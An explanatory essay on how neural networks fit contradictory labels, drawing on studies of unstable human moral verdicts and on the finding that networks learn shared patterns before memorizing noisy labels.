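# How neural networks fit contradictory training labels and whether simplicity bias cleans them

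## Contradictory labels and what it would mean to clean them

Engineers often train a neural network by collecting inputs, asking people to attach an answer to each, and adjusting the network until its outputs agree with those answers. Each answer is called a label, such as "cat" for a photograph, "spam" for an email, or "wrong" or "acceptable" for a described act. The people who supply labels, called annotators, make mistakes and disagree, so large datasets usually contain contradictory labels. These are either different labels on the same input or labels on similar inputs that no single simple rule fits.

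Networks often cope with such data better than one might expect. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) reported that they tend to learn the patterns many examples share before they fit the exceptions. This gives some hope that a network trained on inconsistent human moral verdicts might be more consistent than the people who gave them. Whether it would be depends on the kind of contradiction in the verdicts and on what counts as clean.

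### How a network learns from a label

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large network has millions or billions of them. The classifier computes a score for each possible label, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which serve as probabilities. Given an account of someone breaking a promise, a classifier with two labels might output 0.7 for "wrong" and 0.3 for "acceptable".

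The usual measure of error in training is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label in the data. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. If the network gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7, the loss is −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51 bits, when the annotator wrote "wrong", and −log₂ 0.3, or 1.74 bits, when the annotator wrote "acceptable". The loss approaches zero as the probability of the given label approaches one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The formula uses only the given label, so the loss is calculated the same way whether or not that label is correct.

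Gradient descent then lowers the loss by computing which small change to each parameter would reduce it, moving all the parameters a small step in that direction, and repeating this many times over the data. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that the gradient of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the observed outcome, which is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other. If the predicted probability of "wrong" is 0.7, a label of "wrong" gives a gradient of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and the step raises the score for "wrong". A label of "acceptable" gives 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, so the step lowers that score, and the gradient is more than twice as large.

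### Identical accounts and similar ones

A training set might contain ten accounts of a broken promise, eight labelled "wrong" and two labelled "acceptable". Suppose first that the accounts are identical, because ten annotators read one text. A network always returns the same output for the same input, so it cannot match all ten labels. If p is its probability for "wrong", each of the eight labels contributes p − 1 to the signal and each of the two contributes p. The total is 10p − 8, which is zero at p = 0.8.

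The best output is therefore the proportion of annotators who said "wrong". The remaining loss is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits per label, which training cannot remove. A more confident output of 0.99 raises the average loss to 1.34 bits per label. Dive into Deep Learning gives the similar example of a blurry photo that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt, where (0.6, 0.4) is the output with the lowest expected loss. When identical inputs have conflicting labels, cross-entropy thus favours matching the label proportions over choosing one label.

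Now suppose the ten accounts differ. One person promised a lift to the airport, another promised to repay a loan by Friday, and so on. A network can in principle give each account its own answer, and a large one can do this whatever the labels are. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomly relabelled CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of their networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, and 9.78% on new images, which is about what guessing achieves. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n inputs described by d numbers each. For ten accounts of a hundred numbers each, that is 120 parameters.

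So the floor of 0.72 bits disappears once the inputs differ, and the loss can fall towards zero. The network can lower it by learning features common to many examples, which *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls pattern learning, or by learning details peculiar to one example, which it calls memorization learning.

The ten labels do not determine what the network will output for an eleventh account. It may have stored the two "acceptable" labels as isolated exceptions and still output "wrong" for similar accounts, or it may have inferred a broader permission from them, perhaps that promises about money are not binding. Either network would fit the training data perfectly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe this as a textbook case of underdetermination: many models fit the data, they disagree about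 unseen cases, and the learning algorithm has to choose among them. The labels could be cleaned only through how the algorithm makes that choice, or earlier, while the network has not yet learned to tell the ten accounts apart and treats them as identical.

### Kinds of wrong label

Engineers call a label noisy when it differs from the reference label, the one they treat as correct. In symmetric noise, every wrong label is equally likely, whatever the input. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the standard formula: with K possible labels and a noise rate δ, the correct label is kept with probability 1 − δ and replaced by each of the others with probability δ/(K − 1). An annotator labelling hundreds of moral cases who occasionally presses the wrong key produces this kind of noise. A slightly more complex model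 lets the noise rate depend on the correct label. For example, an annotator reluctant to condemn might change "wrong" to "acceptable" one time in five and never do the reverse.

Neither model accounts for the individual example, though real errors usually depend on it. In input-dependent noise, the rate or direction of error varies with features of the example. Islam and colleagues produced this noise by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. As the contrast of one photograph fell, a dog's fur and snout faded until its silhouette looked like a black cat. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels then failed in ways that did not appear at comparable rates of another kind of noise, so the rate alone is a poor guide to the damage. A moral counterpart is a long account of someone who has made incompatible promises to two people, which annotators will misjudge more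 often than a plain account. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), most methods built by then assumed that noise does not depend on the input.

A patterned error is a set of wrong labels that a rule can predict from the input. Suppose annotators excuse a broken promise whenever the person let down is a foreigner, and the two accounts labeled "acceptable" among the ten are exactly the two in which that person is a foreigner. The features then determine which labels are wrong, rather than only changing the odds of a mistake.

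One tired person can produce several of these at once. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. The surgeon had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients better than others. Grogginess may push such a decision in any direction, but a preference for certain patients pushes it towards them every time. Having many annotators complicates things further, because the usual models assume that one process generated all the noise in a dataset. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) contrasts this assumption with labels gathered from many people.

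All of these definitions assume a reference label. The degraded photograph has one, because the original shows a dog, but it is disputed whether the broken promise has one, and the labels cannot supply it. An eight-to-two split on one text could come from ten people who share a view and each make a mistake with probability one in five, or from a population in which a fifth sincerely think the act was fine. The data, the best output of 0.8 and the remaining 0.72 bits are the same in both cases.

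### Three things "cleaning" could mean

The word covers at least three different achievements, and the ten identical accounts are enough to pull them apart.

Cleaning the labels can mean removing random slips. If the two annotators who wrote "acceptable" pressed the wrong key, a clean output puts nearly all the probability on "wrong". But if they read the text carefully and meant what they wrote, there is no slip to remove, and a probability of 0.8 on "wrong" is already clean.

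Returning the majority verdict is different, because it gives "wrong" in both situations. It only requires reporting the most likely label instead of the whole distribution. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that when every expert is equally likely to supply any given label, the model with the lowest cross-entropy is the average of the experts and never outperforms the best of them. Taking that model's most likely answer amounts to a majority vote, which can outperform every expert.

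How much a majority vote improves on a single annotator depends on whether the annotators' errors are independent. If ten annotators each mislabel one case in five, independently, six or more of them will be wrong together on fewer than one case in a hundred. If they all mislabel the same cases, the vote is wrong on one case in five, no better than a single annotator. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated independent errors with a hundred "experts" who each had only a fifth of a set of invented facts right. A model trained on the experts' writings answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which makes the vote unreliable.

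In the most ambitious sense, cleaning the labels means correcting a mistake made by the majority. Suppose the promise-breaker had stopped to help an injured cyclist, and eight of the ten annotators skimmed past that sentence. The two who chose "acceptable" were then right, but no way of averaging the ten labels gives their answer. The network could still learn it from other examples. If annotators excuse emergencies in a thousand other accounts, a rule that fits those accounts also covers this one, provided that the network does not go on to fit these ten labels too. If annotators overlook emergencies in every account, no pattern in their labels can correct the mistake.

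### The hopeful argument and its premise

A reasonable argument for optimism goes roughly as follows. People share many moral principles but apply them unevenly, because they are tired, distracted or fond of someone involved. Since the principles explain a great many verdicts and each lapse explains only one, a learner that favours simple functions will find the principles and follow them even where a verdict does not fit. The resulting model will be more consistent than its teachers, because it applies to every case the standards they applied to most.

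There is also a reply available to anyone who objects that the engineers are smuggling in their own morality. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that people themselves regard ignorance, confusion and bias as distortions, at least in the judgements of others. To predict what someone would say without them is to apply that person's own standards, and the result would be "corrected moral judgments" free of "fleeting foibles". (Their own proposal does not rely on simplicity to get there. It starts from features that surveys identify as morally relevant.)

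The argument works only if the errors are harder to compress than the truth. Suppose the example had a thousand different accounts, eight hundred labelled "wrong" and two hundred labelled "acceptable", and that "breaking a promise is wrong" is the correct rule for all of them. That rule is short. If the two hundred exceptions fall haphazardly, the only way to reproduce them is to list them, which takes about 717 bits and doesn't help predict the label of the next account. But if the exceptions are exactly the accounts in which the person let down was a foreigner, one extra clause covers them all. A preference for short descriptions would keep that clause, because it is no longer for a million accounts than for a thousand and it also predicts the next label.

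Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a single word for "promise to one of us", the prejudiced rule about promises is as short as the fair one. Sterkenburg and colleagues also know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to good predictions on new cases.

Some direct evidence on the premise comes from arithmetic and algebra, not morals. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability, measured against every wrong solution the error generator could have written. At 86 million parameters, the correct solutions got 59%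 when the errors were random and about 49% when a single false rule produced them. They did somewhat better against a false rule that was constructed differently. Making a false rule longer by having it store more constants did not reliably weaken it. The result depended on whether the model could learn to predict which wrong answer would appear. The premise should therefore probably be that the errors must be hard to predict from the input, regardless of the length of their description.

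A deeper difficulty in correcting majority mistakes is that a preference for simplicity may not separate people's mistakes from their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who sees everything a person does and tries to divide it into the person's values and the reasoning, including biases, that turns those values into action. Many divisions fit the behaviour equally well. In one of the simplest, the person values exactly what they did at every moment and makes no mistakes. In another, the values are reversed and the person acts against them. The sensible division, in which people have decent aims and familiar failings, is more complicated than these, so a preference for simplicity does not select it. Selecting it requires an added assumption about which parts of the behaviour are failings.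 Similarly, the shortest account of a prejudiced set of moral labels may well treat the prejudice as one of the annotators' values.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg list sources of both kinds of error. Forgetfulness and inattention can cause mistakes that depend little on who is in the story. Favouritism towards friends and family, like racial or gender prejudice, causes errors in the same direction each time, on cases that a network can recognise from the text.

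## How human moral verdicts contradict each other

Asking the same people again is one way to find out whether an eight-to-two split comes from slips or from sincere dissent. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained sixty such choices, and participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, but the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the repeats harder to recognise. They meant three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial.

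### One person, asked again

Many participants dropped out, so the results come from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more frequent answer, so the lowest possible score was 50%. Average stability was at least 99% on the easy choices. On the controversial ones, people gave their less frequent answer about 10 to 18% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed any of the six answers.

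This measure makes people look more consistent than comparing two of their answers would. A person who picks Patient A on 80% of occasions will give different answers on two random occasions 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. For the least stable pair of patients in the second study, two answers from the same person would differ about one time in five.

Repetition also helps with the eight-to-two problem. For another pair in that study, 53% of all answers favoured Patient A and 47% Patient B. If everyone had tossed a coin each time, a person who saw the pair twenty times would have given their more frequent answer about 59% of the time. The actual average was 86%. Most of the split therefore came from people disagreeing with each other fairly consistently, and a smaller part came from individuals changing their own answers.

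Slips of the hand explain little of that smaller part. In the second study a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste does not seem to be the cause either. On the controversial pairs, answers that broke with a person's habit took longer than the others, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on average for one pair. A better predictor was how close the call was for that particular person. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this by fitting each person's choices with the formula

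log [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ βⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ),

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the two patients' values on a feature such as years on the waiting list, and βⱼ is the weight the person seems to give that feature. The sum is the gap between the patients' priority scores. At a gap of zero either choice has a probability of 50%. A gap of 2 gives the leading patient 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. On the controversial pairs, people with larger gaps were more stable, with a correlation of 0.43.

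Cleaning the labels by discarding the unstable ones would remove answers to close calls, which, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, are the most informative about where a person draws the line. Some people may also have changed their answers without changing their view, because they were indifferent between the two patients.

In a second analysis, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. This comparison probably exaggerates how much people differ from themselves, because each model of a single session had at most sixty answers to learn from, while the models used to compare different people had all of a person's sessions. Even for simulated people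 who always followed one fixed rule, models of different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

### Random answers and real changes

Some changed answers may reflect changes of view, which a model ought to follow. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these from random responding in a larger group of 404 people who completed three to five sessions of a similar kidney task. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated choices 6 to 20% of the time. They changed them least often when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

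Keswani and colleagues measured two things for each person. Response stability is the measure already described. Model stability concerns the rule behind the answers. The researchers fitted a logistic model to each session's sixty choices, and then computed how far the models from two sessions agreed beyond chance:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

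If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and chance would produce 50%, their chance-corrected agreement score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If a person's answers vary but the models fitted to them stay similar, the person is plausibly applying one rule with some randomness. If the models become less similar, the person may have adopted a different rule.

Splitting the participants at the median of each measure gave four groups. In the two largest, 147 people were stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both. Another 55 gave unstable answers but had stable models. They considered many features in every session, and the weights they gave those features hardly changed. The remaining 49 answered the repeated choices consistently while their models changed, partly because they came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them.

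The separation is imperfect. Logistic models fitted to two sets of sixty coin tosses will differ, so someone who answers carelessly can appear to have changed rules without ever having had one. The correlation of 0.65 between the two measures is consistent with this concern. So is the finding that people with unstable answers and unstable models answered faster than people with unstable answers but stable models. Keswani and colleagues accept that the faster group's answers may be more random, and they conclude that it is hard to tell from choices alone why a given individual changed.

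Even a steady trend toward using fewer features is ambiguous. People may have grown tired, in which case a model should probably follow their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case it should follow the later ones.

Models predicted unstable people's choices less accurately. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. When they trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group. They also trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, and its errors on the most unstable group grew with time in three of four tests.

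Keswani and colleagues tested each model against further answers from the same person, and an unstable person's test answers vary as much as the training answers do. Even a model that had learned the person's rule exactly would be counted wrong each time the person departed from it. Some of the 16 points must therefore come from inconsistency in the test answers. The error rates do not show how many, so they cannot establish that instability corrupted what the models learned.

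People also waver on moral questions other than kidney allocation. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one life to save several, and repeated them about a week later. On a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint. Such reversals were least common (8%) for a surgeon who could kill a patient for the organs, and most common (20%) for diverting poisonous gas from five workers towards one. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, close to what other researchers had found with various moral questionnaires.

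If people had changed their minds for a reason, the change should have lasted. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by asking a third time, and got usable answers from 241 people. Those who had switched sides between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching in the third round as those who hadn't. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Many of the reversals may again have come from people near the midpoint, who cross it easily. That cannot explain all of them, because the average reversal covered 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale.

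More than half of the participants reversed at least one rating, usually on only one or two dilemmas, so dismissing a few unreliable annotators would not remove this instability.

### People who disagree with each other

Few datasets contain repeated judgements from the same person. Researchers more often collect one verdict each from many people. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) contains 626,714 verdicts on 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict and usually a reason. Some anecdotes have thousands of verdicts, but the median is eight.

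Users can give one of five verdicts. In Lourie and colleagues' development split, 54.4% of verdicts blamed the other person in the story, 29.8% blamed the author, 8.9% blamed nobody, 4.8% blamed everybody, and 2.1% asked for more information. Users almost all agreed about some anecdotes. When one author wanted to tow the car of a man who had kept using the building's parking after a warning, fourteen users blamed him and the only other reply asked for more information. But users split almost evenly over an author who had kept quiet about a friend who was cheating on his wife. Seven blamed the author and eight blamed someone else.

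*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used 22,451 posts from the same forum in the second half of 2024 and found a similar lean, with 63% of labels clearing the post's author and 27% blaming them. It also notes that earlier work typically kept only the majority verdict or that of the most upvoted comment. Keeping a single verdict makes the seven-to-eight split indistinguishable from the unanimous condemnation of the driver.

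A little of the disagreement in Scruples comes from extraction errors rather than moral differences. A program extracted the verdicts by searching the comments for the forum's abbreviations. Lourie and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the program had misclassified about 9% of the comments it labeled as blaming the author. These labels are factually wrong because they misstate what the commenter wrote.

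### The best possible score on divided labels

No model can predict every verdict when the labels are this divided. To find out how well a perfect model would do, Lourie and colleagues imagined an oracle that is given, for each anecdote, the probability that a random member of the community would give each verdict, but not who actually replied. No model can have a lower expected cross-entropy loss than this oracle. Its loss is the same kind of minimum as the 0.72 bits that remained when ten annotators split eight to two on one text.

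Nobody can observe those probabilities directly, and even five votes out of five do not prove that the whole community agrees. Lourie and colleagues assumed that the probabilities vary across anecdotes according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe variation in a set of proportions, and fitted its parameters α to the vote counts. For an anecdote with counts Y, the plausible probabilities then follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α + Y. In effect, every verdict begins with α imaginary votes. If there were two possible verdicts with one imaginary vote each, a result of five to zero would give the winner an estimated probability of 6/7, or 86%. Lourie and colleagues estimated the floor by averaging the loss over many sets of probabilities drawn in this way. In simulations with a known floor, their estimate was within about 1% of it.

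The method assumes that voters decide independently, but forum users can read other comments before replying, although the reply box comes first on the page and Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the post. If users copy each other, the votes on each anecdote will look more unanimous than the users' independent opinions would be, and the floor will underestimate how much people disagree.

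The estimated floor was 0.742 in natural logarithms, or 1.07 bits per verdict. Giving each of the five verdicts a probability of 20% scores 1.609. The best model, a version of the 2019 language model RoBERTa, scored 1.030, which is two thirds of the way from that score to the floor. But much of that improvement comes from learning that some verdicts are common. Predicting the overall percentages above for every anecdote, without reading any, would score roughly 1.13. RoBERTa closed only about a quarter of the gap between 1.13 and the floor.

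Lourie and colleagues also tested how well the model could predict the winning verdict. They used an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the five verdicts equally. The model scored 0.302, people scored 0.490, and the oracle scored an estimated 0.707. The oracle falls well short of 1 because the verdict that wins among eight voters is often not the one that most of the community would give.

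The model's shortfall on the anecdotes probably came more from poor reading than from poor moral judgment. For a companion dataset, Lourie and colleagues made 10,000 pairs of short action descriptions and had five paid workers say which action in each pair was less ethical. One pair compared telling a mother and grandmother to quiet a toddler in a library with putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. On these pairs the best model scored 0.566, against an estimated floor of 0.498 and 0.693 for guessing. Current models follow long stories much better than RoBERTa did, so RoBERTa's score on the anecdotes is a poor guide to how they would score. But a better model cannot lower the floor, because it comes from disagreement among the voters.

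An ordinary classifier's output can also conflate disagreement among people with the model's own uncertainty. If it gives "the author is wrong" a probability of 0.5, half the community might say so, or the whole community might agree on a verdict that the model can't predict. Lourie and colleagues changed the network's last layer to output a distribution over probabilities instead of one probability per verdict. A narrow distribution around 0.5 then means a divided community, and a wide one means an uncertain model. They trained this version on the full vote counts, and its loss was 1.030, compared with 1.046 for the version trained on winning verdicts alone.

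Lourie and colleagues also had a thousand people judge the same twenty pairs of actions, and tested whether a few hidden traits could explain the disagreement. These traits might reflect, for instance, how much a person cares about harm compared with fairness. They explained very little. People could still have settled moral differences that this test missed, because the pairs combined unrelated actions at random and often neither action was clearly worse. Many of the pairs may have been close calls for everybody.

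### Influences that push in a predictable direction

A person's answers to close calls fall on both sides, while other influences push verdicts in one direction. In a framing effect, people give different verdicts on two descriptions of the same facts. For example, they might judge someone who "kept nine promises out of ten" more kindly than someone who "broke one promise in ten". In an order effect, the verdict on a case depends on which case came before it. Hiring experts may not help much, since Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite studies in which several morally irrelevant influences affected moral philosophers as well as lay people.

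*Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 study, examined what people do about such inconsistencies when they get a second chance. It included a pilot with 148 people, an exploratory study with 451, and a main experiment with 1,313. Participants in the main experiment judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. In the first round, the two answers differed in 62% of pairs, counting even one-point differences. The inconsistent answers were on average about 1.7 points apart.

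In the second round, one group judged the cases again on separate screens. Another saw both cases of a pair on one screen. A third also saw them together, after being shown their first answers and asked whether those were consistent. Each person's inconsistency score was the sum of the differences over the five pairs. It fell on average by 23% in the first group, 38% in the second and 48% in the third, but the further reduction from the prompt in the third group was not statistically significant.

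The average score dropped in the first group, so something pulled people's answers together even without a side-by-side view. Random variation around fixed opinions would have moved some pairs closer together and others further apart, leaving the average about the same. People who openly recognised their inconsistency tended to reduce it more, but some reduced it without recognising it, and others recognised it and left it unchanged. Overall, 46% of the inconsistent pairs became fully consistent, 30% stayed as they were and 7% got worse.

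This gives some support to the hopeful view that people's considered standards are more consistent than their first answers. It also suggests that the usual way of collecting labels is bad, since annotators typically judge one case at a time and never return to it. Annotators may not notice their own inconsistencies without help. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, found that people spot inconsistency more readily in other people's moral judgements than in their own. But greater consistency need not mean less bias. A person who excused a friend and blamed a stranger for the same act can become consistent by blaming both or excusing both.

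### Sorting the contradictions

Not every variation in labels is an error. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) attributes variation to ambiguous items, unsure annotators, genuine disagreement and questions with several correct answers. It avoids "disagreement" as a general term because the word implies that the views cannot all be right. How a network fits the variation depends largely on whether its cause is visible in the input.

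| Source of contradiction | What the variation depends on | Type of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Slips of the hand, misread comments | Chance, and sometimes the label itself | Symmetric noise, or noise whose rate depends on the label |
| Close calls | How evenly the considerations balance for the annotator | Input-dependent noise |
| Tiredness, mood, order of cases | The annotator's circumstances | Random to the network, if the circumstances vary independently of the case |
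| Framing, favouritism, prejudice | The wording of the account or the people in it | Patterned error |
| Settled differences of view | Who is judging | Noise only if one view is the reference |
| Changes of mind | When the person judged | Noise only if one period is the reference |

The way engineers collect the labels can change which row a source belongs in. If each annotator sees the cases in a different random order, order effects will vary between annotators, and a majority vote will tend to cancel them. If everyone sees the same order, the effect pushes all the verdicts on a given case in the same direction, so it shifts the majority verdict too.

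Close calls and settled differences are hard to tell apart because they tend to occur on the same cases. Keswani and colleagues found that individuals wavered most on the choices where people agreed least with each other. Asking the same fifteen people about the cheating friend again would help show whether their split was a close call or a settled difference, but a dataset with one verdict per person has no repeat answers to compare.

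Asking an annotator to judge the same case repeatedly does not reveal a steady bias. An annotator who always excuses friends will give the same verdict each time, and so will one who believes on reflection that we owe friends more. Pairs of cases that differ only in whether the wrongdoer is a friend would reveal that both annotators treat friends differently. But calling this an inconsistency requires a judgment that the two cases are morally equivalent, which the second annotator would deny.

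## Why networks learn shared patterns before exceptions

A network receives the same label for an account whether the person labeling it made a mistake, a close call or a confident judgment. If the network learns some labels sooner than others, the cause must be how the labels relate to the inputs. Most of the evidence comes from photographs, because experimenters can corrupt their labels on purpose and then know exactly which ones are wrong.

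### Experiments with random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained networks to reproduce completely random labels on CIFAR10. They nearly matched that result on ImageNet, a much larger collection, where a network reproduced 95.20% of a million random labels drawn from a thousand categories. They did not adjust the training settings for random labels, which lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

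They also corrupted only part of CIFAR10's labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly whatever share was corrupted, but their error on new photographs climbed steadily with that share, towards the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. At intermediate shares, the networks therefore learned something general from the intact labels and also memorized the corrupted ones. The final scores don't show which happened first, or whether a network that memorizes noise so easily also memorizes real data.

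If a network stored each example separately, then after brief training it should be about equally likely to classify any example correctly. Arpit and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network for one epoch, a single pass through the data, from each of 100 random starting points, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. The networks classified many of the real digits correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. When random pixels replaced the images, error rates varied between examples about as much as chance would produce. For real images with random labels, error rates varied less than for real data but more than chance would produce, so the networks had found some shared patterns even with meaningless labels.

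To follow what happens later in training, Arpit and colleagues measured how complicated a network's function is by its critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that are critical. An input is critical if changing each pixel by at most a small amount r can change the predicted class. They set r to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change no person would notice. A high ratio means that many boundaries between classes run close to the data, as they must if the network gives different answers to similar images.

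On CIFAR10 the critical sample ratio rose gradually during training, and it was higher with random labels than with true ones. Arpit and colleagues then replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels, then fell while the ratio rose steeply. The networks probably learned the general patterns first and needed a more complicated function to fit the noise.

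That evidence is indirect, since it infers from held-out images what the network was doing with the mislabelled ones. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, tracked the mislabelled examples themselves. They flipped 40% of CIFAR10's labels at random and trained a standard image network. Early in training it gave the true class for many of the images whose labels were wrong. Later it switched to the wrong labels. (Liu and colleagues went on to build a training method on this observation.)

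### The arithmetic of the gradient

The explanation starts from the predicted probability minus the label, the quantity that decides how hard each example pushes on a score. For a whole network, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ),

where n is the number of examples, pᵢ holds the predicted probabilities for example i, yᵢ is its label written as ones and zeros, and Jᵢ records how strongly each parameter affects the scores for that example. As Liu and colleagues point out, label noise enters only through pᵢ − yᵢ. A wrong label reverses the push from its own example and leaves the other terms as they were.

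In the earlier example, eight of the ten accounts of broken promises are labelled "wrong" and two "acceptable". We can describe each account by one feature that all ten share, that someone broke a promise, and one feature of its own, such as the airport or the loan due on Friday. An untrained network gives "wrong" a probability of about 0.5, so each of the eight labels pulls the score for "wrong" up with a strength of 0.5, and each of the two pulls it down equally strongly. All ten pulls act on the weight of the shared feature, and they add up to 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3 towards "wrong". Only one account mentions an airport, so the weight of that feature receives a single pull of 0.5.

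So the shared weight at first moves six times as fast as any other. For each of the two dissenting accounts, the shared feature pushes the prediction towards "wrong" with a strength of 3, while the account's own feature pushes it towards "acceptable" with a strength of 0.5. For a while, the network becomes more confident that these two accounts are "wrong", even though they are labelled "acceptable".

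When the probability reaches 0.8, the shared pulls balance, as they did for ten identical accounts, and the shared weight stops moving. But each dissenting account still pulls with a strength of 0.8, against 0.2 for each of the others, and only the weight on that account's own feature can adjust to that pull. The network now starts to learn that the airport promise in particular was "acceptable".

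The two phases separate more cleanly when there are more examples, because a pattern's head start grows with the number of examples that share it. In a linear model with equally strong features, weights that start at zero and small training steps, ten accounts produce only a modest separation. The probability of "wrong" for the two dissenting accounts climbs to about 0.63, then falls, passing 0.5 about three and a half times as far into training as the peak. With a thousand accounts in the same proportions, the same model's shared weight initially grows six hundred times as fast as any other. The probability for the dissenting accounts then gets close to 0.8, and its fall back to 0.5 takes dozens of times as long as its climb.

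### Proofs for simple models

Real inputs do not come with one shared feature and one private one. Liu and colleagues proved a version of the argument in a less tidy setting, for a linear classifier. Their data form two round clusters in p dimensions, centred on v and −v, where v is a vector of length one. The points scatter around each centre with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. Each label has probability Δ of being replaced by a coin toss, so on average a share Δ/2 of the labels are wrong.

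The theorem requires σ to be below a threshold that depends on Δ, and p to lie between (1 − Δ/2)n and n, where n is the number of points. With 20% of labels wrong and a thousand points, that means between 800 and 1,000 dimensions. As n and p grow, the following then holds with a probability approaching one:

- Up to some step T, gradient descent moves the classifier in a direction well correlated with v, which is the direction that separates the true clusters. Accuracy on the mislabelled points, measured against their true classes, rises from about 0.5 to above 0.9999.
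- Over the same period, the differences between prediction and label shrink for the correctly labelled points and grow for the mislabelled ones.
- If training continues without end, the classifier reproduces every label, including the wrong ones.

The last part is possible because a space with this many dimensions has enough directions at right angles to v. A flat boundary can tilt along them until each mislabelled point is on the side that matches its label. The theorem shows that early learning needs neither depth nor any special property of neural networks. It also shows that accuracy on mislabelled points can be nearly perfect even after the network has begun the process that will undo it.

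Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023, *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*) extended the argument to neural networks by comparing the directions in which individual examples push the parameters. They proved that similar inputs affect the parameters in similar ways in very wide two-layer networks, and measured the same effect in networks of up to five layers. Two examples of the same true class therefore push in roughly the same direction if their labels agree, and in roughly opposite directions if one of them is mislabeled.

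When a share δ of the labels is wrong, the correctly labelled examples of a class initially outweigh the mislabelled ones by

(1 − δ) / δ,

which is 4 to 1 in the promise example. The two groups partly cancel, and what remains points where it would have pointed if every label had been correct. Only the step is shorter. If α is the strength of the mislabelled group relative to the correct one, the step shrinks by a factor of (1 − α)/(1 + α). For α = 0.25 that is 0.6. In other words, the network initially trains as though all ten accounts said "wrong", at 60% of the normal speed. Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs*, describe something similar in two-layer networks, where label noise at first slows the growth of the first layer's weights and largely preserves their direction.

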